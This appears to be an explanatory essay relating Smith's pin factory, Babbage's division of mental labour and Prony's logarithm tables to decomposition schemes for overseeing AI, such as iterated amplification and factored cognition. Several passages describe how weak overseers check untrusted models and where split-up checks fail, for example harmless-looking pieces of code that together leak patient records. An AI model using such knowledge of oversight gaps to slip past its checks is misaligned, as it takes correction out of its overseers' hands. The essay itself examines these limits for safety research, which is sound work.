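# Smith's pin factory and Babbage's division of mental labour as models for splitting hard tasks among weaker workers and overseers

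## What does it mean to split a hard task among weaker workers?

The division of labour is the practice of splitting a job into narrow operations and giving them to different people. Adam Smith made it famous in 1776 with his description of a pin factory, and in 1832 the English mathematician Charles Babbage argued that it works for calculation as well as for making pins. AI systems increasingly produce work that the people responsible for it cannot judge as a whole, and some AI researchers hope those people could judge it in pieces. Whether that hope is sound depends largely on what the splitting involves, which is easiest to see by following one task from start to finish.

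### One task, split up

Suppose a small clinic wants to install a free 40,000-line program that backs up patient records. A good security engineer could read it in about a month and say whether it is safe. The clinic has no such engineer, but it can hire people with a few months' training in programming, each of whom can read a hundred lines and describe what the code does.

Somebody first has to turn "is it safe?" into questions that these people can answer. They might start by listing the ways a backup program could do harm, such as sending records to a stranger, altering files it shouldn't touch, or fetching and running more code after installation. They then split the 40,000 lines into 400 pieces of 100 lines and send out each piece with the same questions. Which files, if any, does this piece read? Does it send anything over the network, and if so, where? Does it start another program?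 The reader answers each question and gives line numbers.

To check the work, a second reader goes through the same piece without seeing the first reader's answers. Where the two disagree, a third person reads the lines in question and decides the answer.

The remaining step is to join the findings on the separate pieces. It isn't enough to reject the program if any one piece does something on the list of harms, because pieces that look harmless separately can do harm together. Piece 112 might copy patient names into a temporary store, which a backup program has good reason to do. Piece 305 might send the contents of that store to the program's maker as a crash report, and plenty of harmless programs send crash reports. Neither sheet looks alarming, and only a person who compares the two will notice that patient names are leaving the building. So the joining needs its own round of questions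 about what each piece passes to the others, and somebody has to think of those questions.

*Decomposition* means splitting a task in this way, into subtasks whose results somebody can combine into a result for the whole. The *planner* chooses the subtasks and decides how their results fit together. A *worker* is a person or model that carries out a subtask, as the clinic's readers do. An *overseer* is a person or model that judges work and decides whether to accept it. At the clinic, the manager who makes the final decision is an overseer, and so, in a smaller way, is the person who settles disagreements between readers. One person can fill several of these roles.

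AI developers already use arrangements like this, with models in every role. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a lead model that plans a piece of software and assigns the coding to workers. Each assignment must specify the desired behaviour, the files the worker owns, what the worker must leave alone, the tests to run and the caveats to report. Once the parts fit together, the lead assigns verifiers, preferably to code they did not write, and forbids them to change anything. As with pieces 112 and 305, the lead must not take a worker's own tests as proof that the combined program is correct.

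The lead must also keep for itself the connections between parts and any "indivisible core work". That is sensible if the lead can do this work. The clinic's planner may know no more than the readers, and so may be no better able to do the parts that can't be split.

### Weak is not the same as unreliable

A worker or overseer is *weak* for a given task if they cannot do or judge all of it alone. The clinic's readers are weak in this sense, though they may still be excellent on a hundred lines. An unreliable worker gets even a small piece wrong too often. A worker can be weak without being unreliable, and the reverse. The security engineer is not weak for this task, but may well be unreliable by line 35,000, after three weeks of reading somebody else's code.

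Weakness and unreliability need different remedies. Splitting the work into smaller pieces helps with weakness but does much less for unreliability, and can make the consequences worse because there are more answers to get wrong. A reader who fills in 98 sheets out of 100 correctly will still return about eight bad ones over the whole program. The usual remedy for unreliability is to ask two readers and compare their answers, which helps only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes.

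A bad result can also be the planner's fault. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a formal treatment of how a person might verify a language model's claims by questioning it, distinguishes how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. At the clinic, if the planner's question sheet never mentions temporary stores, it will pass a bad program even if every reader fills it in perfectly.

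How reliable people are on small pieces of work depends on the pieces. A question can be short enough for one person to answer in one go and still be hard to answer correctly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on questions of the sort an AI overseer might face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The raters took one question at a time. Committees of three, voting without AI help, got 62.5% of the questions right, and an AI model got 65.3% of the same questions right. The researchers deliberately chose material on which both people and models make mistakes, so these figures should not be read as typical error rates. The questions were also not fragments of a larger task.

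### Cheaper, as good, or beyond anyone's reach

Enthusiasm for dividing work often runs together three claims that need quite different evidence.

One is about cost: division makes work cheaper. Babbage's version of the argument is that an employer who divides the work can buy only the skill that each operation needs, instead of paying an expert's wage for the easy parts too. This is the *Babbage principle*, and the clinic's arithmetic shows how it goes. Say the engineer reads 250 lines an hour and charges £100 an hour. The whole program then takes 160 hours and costs £16,000. Say a reader earns £20 an hour and needs half an hour for each sheet. With two readers on every piece that is 400 hours, or £8,000. The divided job takes far more labour and costs half as much, before paying the planner. (The prices are invented, but the pattern is the one Babbage had in mind.)

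Another claim is that the divided work is as good as a skilled person's. Its low cost does not establish this, but the clinic could test it by hiring the engineer for one day to read twenty of the 400 pieces, then comparing the answers with the readers' sheets. The engineer could also check the planner's questions, and would probably notice the gap about temporary stores. All this costs £800 and works well if there is an engineer to hire.

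The most ambitious claim is that division achieves what no participant could have achieved alone. Suppose the program is so intricate that no engineer anywhere can follow it. The readers can still fill in their sheets, but nobody can do the whole job for comparison, and nobody can look at the plan and say with authority that its questions cover the ways such a program could do harm. AI oversight needs this claim because if a model is better at a task than every person available to supervise it, then the supervisors are weak by definition, and so is any person who might draw up their plan. Evidence that division saves money, or that divided work can match an expert's, is encouraging but doesn't establish this claim.

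The words "could not have achieved alone" are ambiguous, because a person may lack either the time or the understanding to do a task. Gaspard de Prony, the French engineer who directed a vast set of logarithm tables in the 1790s, reckoned that a lifetime would be too short to compute them even with three or four able helpers, though he could have done any single step himself. Adding workers can make up for a lack of time, but whether it can make up for a lack of understanding is far more contentious. People can easily mistake the first kind of success for the second.

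### Why AI developers care

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that aim to let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. A much-quoted definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as how to supervise AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setup, in which a trusted but weak judge follows a procedure to try to get useful and honest work out of a powerful but untrusted model.

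Decomposition is one of several families of such procedures. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. The best-known proposal based on decomposition is iterated amplification, in which an overseer answers hard questions by dividing them among copies of a model, and the model then learns to imitate the result. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the idea as breaking hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that humans can supervise and recombine.

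This need already exists. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Shi and colleagues worry more generally that the human at the end of the chain is "fast becoming the weak link".

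At present, the shortage seems to be mostly of hours rather than understanding. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is beyond an expert's grasp. Christian Catalini of the MIT Sloan School of Management makes a similar economic argument, which MIT Sloan (2026) summarises: AI can produce complex work at almost no cost, while the time a human needs to check it is fixed by biology. Definitions of scalable oversight differ in which shortage they address. An older one, from 2016, concerns how to make good use of limited human attention, while the 2022 one concerns systems that outdo their supervisors. Cheap and competent division of the checking would help a great deal with the 2016 problem, and only the 2022 problem requires the claim about reach.

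It is also the problem on which specialists are least confident. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on it, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Checking whether piece 305 opens a network connection is a crisp task, while judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that an AI system is safe is a fuzzy one, on which the paper argues that human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper lists breaking fuzzy tasks into easier subtasks among the leading candidates for dealing with them, but warns that the existing procedures may not work, because none has a good way of combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight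 procedures in production.

### From pins to logarithms to AI

The early steps in this history are well established, and Lorraine Daston traces them in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. Smith described the pin factory, and Prony, after reading Smith, decided to manufacture logarithms the way pins were manufactured. Babbage was much impressed by Prony's work and proposed replacing Prony's lowest-ranking human calculators with a machine. Later, in 1832, he used Prony's tables as his main proof that mental work can be divided just as manual work can.

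The link from there to AI oversight is looser. Ought, a non-profit research group, used the division of work in modern economies to support *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people or models can do hard thinking through small, self-contained subtasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", a description that would also fit Prony's workshop. But no paper on scalable oversight appears to cite Babbage by name, though a stray footnote is hard to rule out.

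Writers in neighbouring fields do make the connection. In *Lessons from the Ancient History of Crowd Sourcing* (2010), the historian David Grier traced to Babbage the method of cutting a large task into small interchangeable jobs and sending them out with instructions. In *A Model of the Babbage Firm* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans modelled how organisations divide mental work.

A philosopher's 2026 blog post, *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining*, comes closest to discussing Babbage and AI oversight. It is about opacity, which here means that the person responsible for a process cannot follow its steps in time to act on them. In Babbage's account, Prony's calculation seems to have been a divided process that one person could still survey from end to end. The post argues that this is not the norm, because the staff and monitoring that a ruler sets up to cure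 one opacity tend to create another, which then needs monitoring too. It says bureaucracies that rely on AI can expect the same at every level. The clinic is a small example, since its manager began with 40,000 lines of code that nobody there could judge and would end up with 800 sheets of answers and somebody else's plan for joining them.

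## What did dividing the work save in a pin factory?

*Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describes a workshop where ten men made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, and others cut it, sharpened it, made the heads, fixed them on, whitened the pins and stuck them into paper. Smith counted about eighteen operations, so some of the men did two or three each. They were poor and badly equipped, but when they worked hard they could make twelve pounds of pins a day. At 4,000 pins to the pound, that comes to 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith reckoned that an untrained man working alone could make fewer than twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one. On those figures, dividing the work multiplied each man's output by at least 240.

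Smith put the gain down to dexterity, saved time and machinery. People who do one thing all day get quick at it. Smith had seen boys who had never done anything but make nails turn out more than 2,300 a day, while a blacksmith who made nails only as a sideline could seldom pass 1,000. Specialists also lose no time in changing tools, or in what Smith called sauntering between one job and the next. And somebody whose whole attention is on one operation is likely to think of a machine for it. Smith's example was a boy who tied a string to the valve of a steam engine so that he could go and play. (Edwin Cannan, who later edited the book, called this story largely mythical.)

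The figure of 240 depends a good deal on whom Smith compares. He compares ten men who have learned the trade and know the machinery with a solitary pin-maker who knows neither, so the figure reflects training and equipment as well as the division of labour.

### How good were Smith's numbers?

Smith wrote that he had seen a workshop like this, and he may have, but much of his description seems to come from books. Historians usually trace it to the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work that Denis Diderot edited. Peaucelle (2006), in *Adam Smith's use of multiple references for his pin making example*, compared the texts phrase by phrase and concluded that Smith also drew on three other French publications. For instance, the average of 4,800 pins per worker follows from the daily work rates in a 1766 trade dictionary that Smith bought in France.

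The reports behind those publications describe only eight or nine specialised trades, according to *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making* (Peaucelle and Guthrie, 2011). The eighteen operations come from an *Encyclopédie* article by Alexandre Delaire, a literary man who knew little about technology and compiled it from other people's reports. Delaire numbered the steps in the process, and Smith took them for separate jobs. An older dictionary had put the number of workers at twenty-five, apparently because its compiler counted the people in a set of engravings that showed the same workers several times.

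Smith's figure for the man working alone has no known source, and Peaucelle and Guthrie think he invented it. They offer a better comparison, the test for becoming a master in the old pin-makers' guild. After four years as an apprentice and one as a journeyman, a candidate had to make a thousand pins, doing every operation himself. If that took half a day, a skilled man working alone could make about 2,000 pins a day, and the gain from division falls from 240 times to 2.4 times. The half-day is a guess, and the guild's tools were cruder than those of the later workshops, so 2.4 is unreliable too. But even if the thousand pins took six full days, the gain would be about 29 times.

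Local records from Normandy, where the French trade was based, raise a further doubt. In 1807 the town of Bourth had 155 people in four specialised pin trades, and 134 others whom the census listed simply as pin-makers, labourers or journeymen. A 1746 contract required one man to do practically everything, from drawing the wire to whitening the pins. Peaucelle and Guthrie conclude that more division did not make these workshops more productive. The records don't give each workshop's output, so the two infer this mostly because everyone used the same tools and workshops of all sizes survived side by side. This evidence is suggestive, and it at least shows that employers could get by without much specialisation.

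The French pin-makers also found a step where dividing the work further did not help. Fixing the head on the pin took longer than all the other operations together, so by Smith's reasoning it was the obvious one to divide. Some workshops tried having children thread the heads onto the wires while women did the hammering, but they went back to having each woman do both jobs alone, threading with her left hand and hammering with her right hand and foot.

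### The cause that Babbage added

In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Babbage accepted the causes Smith gave but thought the advantage in dexterity was mostly temporary. He wrote that after three or four years, people who switch between operations will not be very far behind those who never do. He added that a beginner who learns one operation instead of all of them becomes useful sooner and ruins less material. He also thought Smith had missed the most important cause.

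That cause was the Babbage principle. Babbage applied it to strength as well as skill, since anyone making a whole pin must also be strong enough for the heaviest operation. He later learned that the Italian economist Melchiorre Gioja had made the same point in 1815, and he said so in his preface. Cannan noted that Smith had partly ignored and partly denied the advantage of giving people work that suits their age, sex, size or strength.

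To quantify the principle, Babbage calculated the cost of each operation in making one pound of pins in England. A shilling (s.) is twelve pence (d.).

| Operation | Worker | Hours per pound | Pence per pound | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | Man | 0.36 | 1.25 | 3s. 3d. |
| Straightening the wire | Woman | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1s. |
| Straightening the wire | Girl | 0.30 | 0.14 | 6d. |
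| Pointing | Man | 0.30 | 1.78 | 5s. 3d. |
| Twisting and cutting heads | Boy | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4½d. |
| Twisting and cutting heads | Man | 0.04 | 0.21 | 5s. 4½d. |
| Heading | Woman | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1s. 3d. |
| Whitening (tinning) | Man | 0.11 | 0.67 | 6s. |
| Whitening (tinning) | Woman | 0.11 | 0.33 | 3s. |
| Papering | Woman | 2.13 | 3.20 | 1s. 6d. |
| **All seven operations** | **Ten people** | **7.69** | **12.87** | |

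Babbage then imagined giving the whole job to the man who whitens the pins, and generously assumed he could do every operation as fast as the specialists. This man earns 6s. a day, or 6d. an hour over the twelve-hour day that Babbage's arithmetic implies. For the 7.69 hours the job takes, he would be paid 46.14 pence, compared with 12.87 pence for the ten specialists together. Babbage wrote that the pins would cost three and three-quarter times as much, though his own figures give a ratio of about 3.6.

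This saving comes from giving most of the hours to low-paid workers. None of it comes from Smith's causes, since both methods take the same number of hours. The three operations for which someone earned more than 5s. a day took about 27 minutes of skilled men's time per pound of pins. Heading and papering together took more than six hours, and the women who did them earned 1s. 3d. and 1s. 6d. a day. Babbage saw that, in general, separating out an operation saves the most money when that operation needs great skill for a very short time.

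The 3.6 figure needs care because Babbage treated wages as a measure of skill, yet no man in his table earned less than 3s. a day. Heading took practice, since an ordinary worker headed 10,000 to 15,000 pins a day and a very good one 20,000. In Normandy, according to Peaucelle and Guthrie, men could stand in for one another but would not take over women's operations at women's pay. So some of the employer's saving came from paying for less skill, and some came from paying women less than men.

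The sum also assumes that every specialist is busy all day. One man could whiten pins as fast as 37 women could head them, so a workshop with a single header would have had almost no work for its whitener. Babbage noticed this problem in French figures from about 1760. The person who turned the grinding wheel seems to have been idle half the time because the pointer was away working at another factory. Peaucelle and Guthrie calculate that a French workshop needed about 21 people, eleven of them heading, to keep its specialists busy. Most of the workshops around Bourth had fewer than ten people, which may be why they kept so many who could do a bit of everything.

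### Somebody still needs the skill

The Babbage principle lets an employer buy less skill, but someone must still have the skill each task requires. Pointing pins took considerable skill, and the pointer still earned 5s. 3d. a day however finely the employer divided the other work. If nobody in the district had known how to whiten pins, making whitening a separate job would not have produced any white pins. Tempering needles (hardening the steel by heat) also required great skill and experience, but one worker could temper three or four thousand at once. The factory therefore paid for only a moment of that worker's time per needle, though the needles would have been useless without tempering.

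The dexterity Smith described accounts for some of the saving, since one operation is easier to learn than eighteen and practice makes workers faster. But practice makes them faster at an operation they could already do, such as heading pins.

The wages in Babbage's table also leave out whoever arranged the work. Babbage thought that workmen were the best people to improve the tools for their own operations, but that combining those tools into one machine took a wide knowledge of machinery and the ability to make mechanical drawings. He suspected that many early manufacturers had failed because they lacked both. With pins, at least, whoever divided the work had an existing craft to copy. The guild's masters had all made pins from start to finish, so the trade had plenty of people like the security engineer whom the clinic could not afford. Any of them could have checked whether a divided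 workshop had left out a step. The pin factory is therefore good evidence that division can make a job cheaper, but it doesn't show whether division works on a job that nobody involved could do alone.

Checking was easy too. According to Babbage, the headers spoiled about one pin in a hundred, or some 55 in every pound, and women later picked out the bad ones for melting down. His table has no separate line for this work. Almost anybody can spot a crooked head, even someone who could not have put it on straight, and one bad pin does not damage the others. Babbage knew that many other goods cost far more to check. The clinic's sheets are an example, because a sheet marked "no network connection" looks exactly the same whether or not the entry is correct.

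### What narrow work does to the workers

Smith chose a product as trifling as pins because the whole workforce of a small trade can fit into one building, where a visitor can see all of it at once. A large trade may divide its work much further, he explained, but each branch employs so many people that nobody can see more than one branch at a time. His example of the other extreme is a labourer's woollen coat, which requires shepherds, wool-combers, dyers, spinners and weavers, as well as the sailors who fetch the dyes and the miners who dig ore for the shears. Smith thought the total number of people involved was beyond calculation.

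The coat is better support than the pins for the idea that divided work can produce what no single worker could, because nobody on that list could have made it alone from nothing. However, nobody on the list had to plan the coat or approve the whole of it. Each trade bought from the one before, and a weaver can presumably tell bad yarn from good. An overseer who must accept or reject one large piece of work has no such checks to rely on.

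Smith was cheerful about the division of labour in his first chapter, but in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* he warned of what it does to workers. He wrote that people who spend their lives on one or two simple operations never have to think their way around a difficulty, so they lose the habit of thinking and generally become "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". In his view, they can no longer judge their country's interests, or even many of the ordinary duties of private life. He expected this to happen to most working people unless the government worked to prevent it.

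Smith says in Book I that workers who do one narrow task invent machines, but in Book V he says they have no occasion to invent anything. Both claims can be true if they concern different kinds of thinking. A boy can work out that a string will move his valve without knowing whether the engine is a good one. Smith gave no evidence of how common either outcome was, but the distinction matters for anyone who hopes to recruit overseers from workers who each do one narrow task. After a year of filling in sheets, the clinic's readers would be very quick at spotting network connections, but probably no better at deciding which questions belong on the sheet.

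Smith expected the wider view to come instead from the few people who have no particular occupation and enough leisure to study everyone else's. A society with many occupations, he wrote, gives them endless material, and comparing one kind of work with another makes their minds unusually sharp and broad. But he added that unless they happen to hold some very particular position, their abilities may do little for the good government of their society.

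### Economists after Babbage

Babbage's employer knows in advance which operations are hard, but with mental work often nobody does. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled how a firm might cope. In his model, production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the ones they can't solve up to specialists in rarer and harder problems. Gans, in a summary of the model, stresses that the only way to find out whether people know an answer is to ask them. The firm has to balance the production time lost to asking against the money spent teaching workers enough that they needn't ask.

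This improves on Babbage because it saves the experts' time without anybody having to sort the problems beforehand. But it relies on workers to notice when they are stuck, and a worker who is confidently wrong won't pass the problem up. It also requires somebody further up who knows the answer.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) extends this kind of model to firms that use AI. Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, and every AI agent has the same fixed level. A firm can have two layers, with workers who attempt problems and solvers who help when the workers fail. In the model, no firm ever uses AI in both layers, because an AI solver would know the answers to exactly the same problems as an AI worker and so couldn't help when the worker failed. According to a summary by IESE Business School, people who know more than the AI always have something to do,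 because they can specialise in the problems it can't solve.

That result is discouraging for schemes like iterated amplification, in which copies of one AI model help or supervise each other. But the theoretical model behind it leaves out most of what such schemes depend on. Its workers don't make slips that a second look would catch, and none of them makes a hard problem easier by breaking it up.

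Babbage sorted operations by the skill they required, but in Gans's model of the "Babbage firm", the best person for a question depends on how they arrive at an answer, not on their skill or the question's complexity.

The model places all possible questions along a line, and the firm already knows the answers at a few points on it. A specialist starts from one known point and reasons outwards from first principles. At a distance *s* from that point, the specialist's answer is worth 1 − η*s*², where η sets how quickly the reasoning gets harder. A generalist makes an estimate from the known answers on either side. If those are a distance *X* apart, the estimate is worth on average 1 − *s*(*X* − *s*)/(*Xq*), where a larger *q* means that the firm can tolerate larger errors. (Neither value can fall below zero.)

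Suppose *X* is 8, *q* is 10 and η is 0.005. For a question halfway between the known points, the specialist's answer is worth 0.92 and the generalist's 0.80, so the specialist should take it. At a distance of 7, close to the far point, the specialist's answer is worth only about 0.76 and the generalist's 0.91, even though their skills haven't changed.

The generalist's estimate gets worse as the known points get further apart, and with these numbers it is worthless midway between points that are 40 or more apart. A firm can prevent this by moving specialists from today's questions to establishing new known points, so that generalists can handle the questions in between. Gans also assumes that the manager can see how far each question lies from what the firm already knows, and so can tell when the generalist's estimate will do. That is a strong assumption for an unfamiliar problem, but a reasonable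 one for a mathematical table, where a few mathematicians can work out in advance how far apart the known values can safely be. Prony had such mathematicians, and under them he put dozens of workers who mostly knew only how to add and subtract.

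## Did Prony's logarithm tables let beginners do mathematicians' work?

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. To multiply two long numbers, an eighteenth-century astronomer would look up the logarithm of each in a printed table, add the two, and then find the number whose logarithm was the sum. In the 1790s, as part of the metric system, France decided to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, which made the existing tables of sines and tangents useless. The government asked Prony, who ran the national land survey, to produce new ones. In *On the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometric Tables*, a talk from 1824, Prony recalled being ordered to produce the most impressive calculation anyone had ever carried out or even imagined.

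Much of the popular account comes from Prony, who was not a reliable witness. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, examined the surviving manuscripts and payrolls and found a smaller, messier operation than that account describes. The story that Prony got the idea from a copy of Smith in a bookshop also has problems. He said he was teaching at the École Polytechnique at the time, but the school did not exist yet, and his 1801 account of the tables doesn't mention Smith.

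### Who did what

Prony split the work among three groups. A handful of mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and decided how many digits to keep. Seven or eight calculators, who knew calculus, used the formulas to work out starting values. They wrote these at the top of blank sheets, sent the sheets out, and checked the completed ones. The third group, the computers (then a word for people), filled in the remaining lines. They only had to know how to add, subtract and write legible figures. Prony reckoned that the tables held about 2.3 million numbers, and that at most 1% came from formulas and the rest from the computers' sums.

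Babbage compared the arrangement to a cotton mill, where one person designs the machinery, engineers build it, and many less skilled people run it. The pin factory is a less apt comparison because, as Roegel points out, each pin-maker had his own operation, whereas nearly all of Prony's computers did the same job side by side. The main division was between people who understood the mathematics and people who didn't need to. This division follows the Babbage principle and has little to do with Smith's point about dexterity.

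How much money it saved is less clear. Babbage wrote that an employer can always buy this sort of labour cheaply. But Roegel found a payroll for the autumn of 1794 in which at least five probable computers are in the same pay class (3,200 to 4,000 livres a year) as Charles Haros, who devised formulas for logarithms. Other computers earned less. One of them, Louis Saget, asked for a rise, arguing that he could do 200 logarithms a day and was getting 2,600 francs when his colleagues got 3,400. Prony gave him 3,000.

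### Making a table by adding

Babbage explained the computers' work with a table of squares:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

A first difference is the gap between one square and the next, and a second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next. The second difference is always 2, so somebody who has only the top row (1, 3 and 2) can continue the table indefinitely without multiplying. They add 3 to 1 to get the next square, 4, and add 2 to 3 to get the next first difference, 5. Then they add 5 to 4 to get 9, and 2 to 5 to get 7. This is the *method of differences*, and the person using it doesn't need to know that the numbers are squares.

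Logarithms are harder because no order of their differences is exactly constant. For a large number *n*, the first difference is about 0.4343/*n*, the second about −0.4343/*n*², the third about 2 × 0.4343/*n*³, and the sixth about −120 × 0.4343/*n*⁶. Near 10,000, each order of differences is thousands of times smaller than the one before. The method therefore treats some order as constant for a run of entries and ignores the higher orders.

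For the first few thousand numbers above 10,000, Prony's computers treated the sixth difference as constant for 200 steps at a time, although it shrinks by about a ninth between 10,000 and 10,200. This approximation and other sources of error, such as rounding, made their logarithm for 10,200 too small by 7 units in the fourteenth decimal place. The differences are smaller for larger numbers, so the computers could usually stop at the fifth or fourth.

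Somebody also had to work out the top row by a method other than adding differences. To find the logarithm of a prime number such as 103, the calculators averaged the logarithms of its neighbours, 102 and 104, and added a correction of about 0.4343/(2*n*² − 1). Since 102 is 2 × 3 × 17 and 104 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 13, they could find the neighbours' logarithms by adding logarithms they already had. They could then add 2 to the logarithm of 102 to get that of 10,200. The starting differences took more work and came from longer versions of the formulas above.

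### How errors grow

Suppose the person who fills in the top row of the table of squares writes 3 for the second difference instead of 2, and the computer then makes no mistakes. The first differences will be wrong by 1 after one step, by 2 after two steps, and so on, and these errors add up in the squares. After 99 steps, the table gives 100² as 14,851 instead of 10,000.

Errors in higher differences grow much faster. Over *p* steps, an error of one unit in the *k*th difference grows to *p*(*p* − 1)(*p* − 2)…(*p* − *k* + 1)/*k*! units. So an error of one unit in a constant fourth difference becomes 3,764,376 units after 99 steps.

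Prony and Babbage gave different accounts of how many steps the computers took from each starting value. Prony described sheets of a hundred lines, with 99 for the computer to fill in. Babbage, in a letter of 1822 to the chemist Humphry Davy, said that the starting values for the logarithms were 200 numbers apart. Roegel's examination of the manuscripts confirms Babbage's figure for the logarithms. The calculators supplied a new starting value every 200 numbers for logarithms from 10,000 upwards, and every 200 steps for the logarithms of tangents. For the logarithms of sines, the gap was 200 steps over most of the first half of the right angle and 1,000 in the second half. Only the plain sines, with a starting value every 100 steps, match Prony's description.

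The mathematicians dealt with this growth by keeping more digits in the differences than in the logarithms. They wanted 12 reliable decimals, so they had the logarithms computed to 14 and the differences to as many as 25. The table shows the error that builds up over 200 steps if each starting number is wrong by one unit in its last place.

| Starting number | Decimals kept | Growth over 200 steps | Resulting error, in units of the 14th decimal |
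|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| First difference | 16 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Second difference | 18 | 19,900 | 1.99 |
| Third difference | 20 | 1,313,400 | 1.31 |
| Fourth difference | 22 | 64,684,950 | 0.65 |
| Fifth difference | 23 | 2,535,650,040 | 2.54 |
| Sixth difference | 25 | 82,408,626,300 | 0.82 |

Even if all seven errors have the same sign, they add up to about ten units in the fourteenth decimal, or one unit in the thirteenth, so the twelfth is nearly always correct. Working this out was the most important planning in the project, and it required more than skill at addition.

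The sum leaves out rounding, which the plan seems to have said too little about. A fifth difference has more decimals than a fourth, so the computer has to round it before adding or subtracting. Just after 45,600, the fifth difference is worth 0.53 of a unit in the fourth difference's last place. The computers rounded this to 1 and subtracted 1 at every step, so after 50 steps the last digits of the fourth difference were 5,976 instead of 5,999. The logarithm itself was then off by only a unit or two in the fourteenth decimal, but by the end of some stretches such errors had grown to 30 units or more. Elsewhere, somebody avoided the problem by carrying an extra digit. Roegel could find no clear rule for when people did this, or for which order of differences they held constant. He concluded that Prony had left a great deal unspecified about addition and subtraction, simple as they look.

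### How the calculators caught mistakes

The calculators could check a sheet with little work. If a computer working on the squares adds 7 to 9 and gets 17, every later square will also be too large by 1. The error carries through to the end of the stretch, where the result should match the next starting value, which the calculators had worked out from a formula without using the computer's sums. By comparing these two numbers, they could test some 200 lines, each of which had taken several additions. Babbage claimed that if a machine did the sums, a correct last number would prove the whole page correct.

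The check was weaker with people. Because of the rounding, the last number was often slightly off even when the computer had made no mistake, so a small slip could pass as an ordinary discrepancy. The check also could not catch a digit that somebody miscopied after finishing the sums, because that mistake affects only one line. The computers had many chances to make such mistakes, since they worked on drafts and copied the results onto the final sheets. When French army geographers used one of the manuscripts for a shorter table, published in 1891, they found single wrong digits in the logarithms of 72,587 and 78,447, both of which were correct in the other manuscript.

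When a minister asked for a small portable table, Prony chose to have it calculated afresh instead of copied from the large tables, because he thought copying would take months and introduce errors. He said his workshop calculated it twice in nine days without a mistake, but Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, puts the time at about five weeks.

The starting values needed separate checks. For the sines, the calculators could use a formula by the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler, which in ordinary degrees is sin *x* + sin(36° − *x*) + sin(72° + *x*) = sin(36° + *x*) + sin(72° − *x*). If the five sines in their table did not satisfy it, at least one was wrong.

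The best-known safeguard was to do every calculation twice. According to a pamphlet that Babbage quotes, Prony set up two workshops that did the same calculations separately and checked each other's results. This caught many mistakes, though people calculating separately sometimes got the same wrong number. The workshops may not have been separate, however. Roegel lists fifteen people who signed sheets in the logarithm volumes, and five of them signed sheets in both copies. Unless somebody mixed up the sheets before binding, the two workshops shared staff. Peaucelle thinks the second calculation mostly came after the first, which would make sharing staff natural.

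### Did the least educated make the fewest mistakes?

Prony said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from computers of "the most limited intelligence", who led an almost automatic existence. Babbage repeated the claim more politely, writing that nine-tenths of the computers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they were usually more accurate than those who knew more. The claim is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get reliable work from unskilled labour.

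Neither of them gave any figures. To test the claim properly, one would need to know how many mistakes each computer made and how much schooling each had. Roegel thinks it should be possible to sort the sheets by handwriting, but the final sheets are corrected copies, so they would not show who made the most mistakes.

The nearest thing to evidence is the table of logarithms from 1 to 10,000, which the better-educated calculators almost certainly computed themselves. The two manuscripts disagree most in this table. Roegel compared 120 values between 1,163 and 1,401 and found that the manuscripts differed on 114, mostly in the last digit or two of nineteen. He suggests that this may support Prony's remark, but gives good reasons to doubt it. The calculators checked the computers' work but may have had nobody to check their own. They may have used different formulas for the two copies. And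 if the aim was again 12 correct decimals, errors in the last few places did not matter. The calculators were also doing a different and harder job than the computers, so their error rate is weak evidence of how an educated person would have done at plain addition.

Even among the computers, a fair comparison would be difficult. Sheets just above 10,000 needed six orders of differences, while sheets near 200,000 needed only three or four, so some people had far fewer sums to do and fewer chances to make mistakes. Prony may also have kept on uneducated people only if they were careful. Some had strong reasons to be careful, since he recalled that many had come to the workshop for refuge from the politics of the Revolution. People who don't understand a calculation may be less tempted to improvise, but the improvising that Roegel found often made the results better.

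### The legend and the payroll

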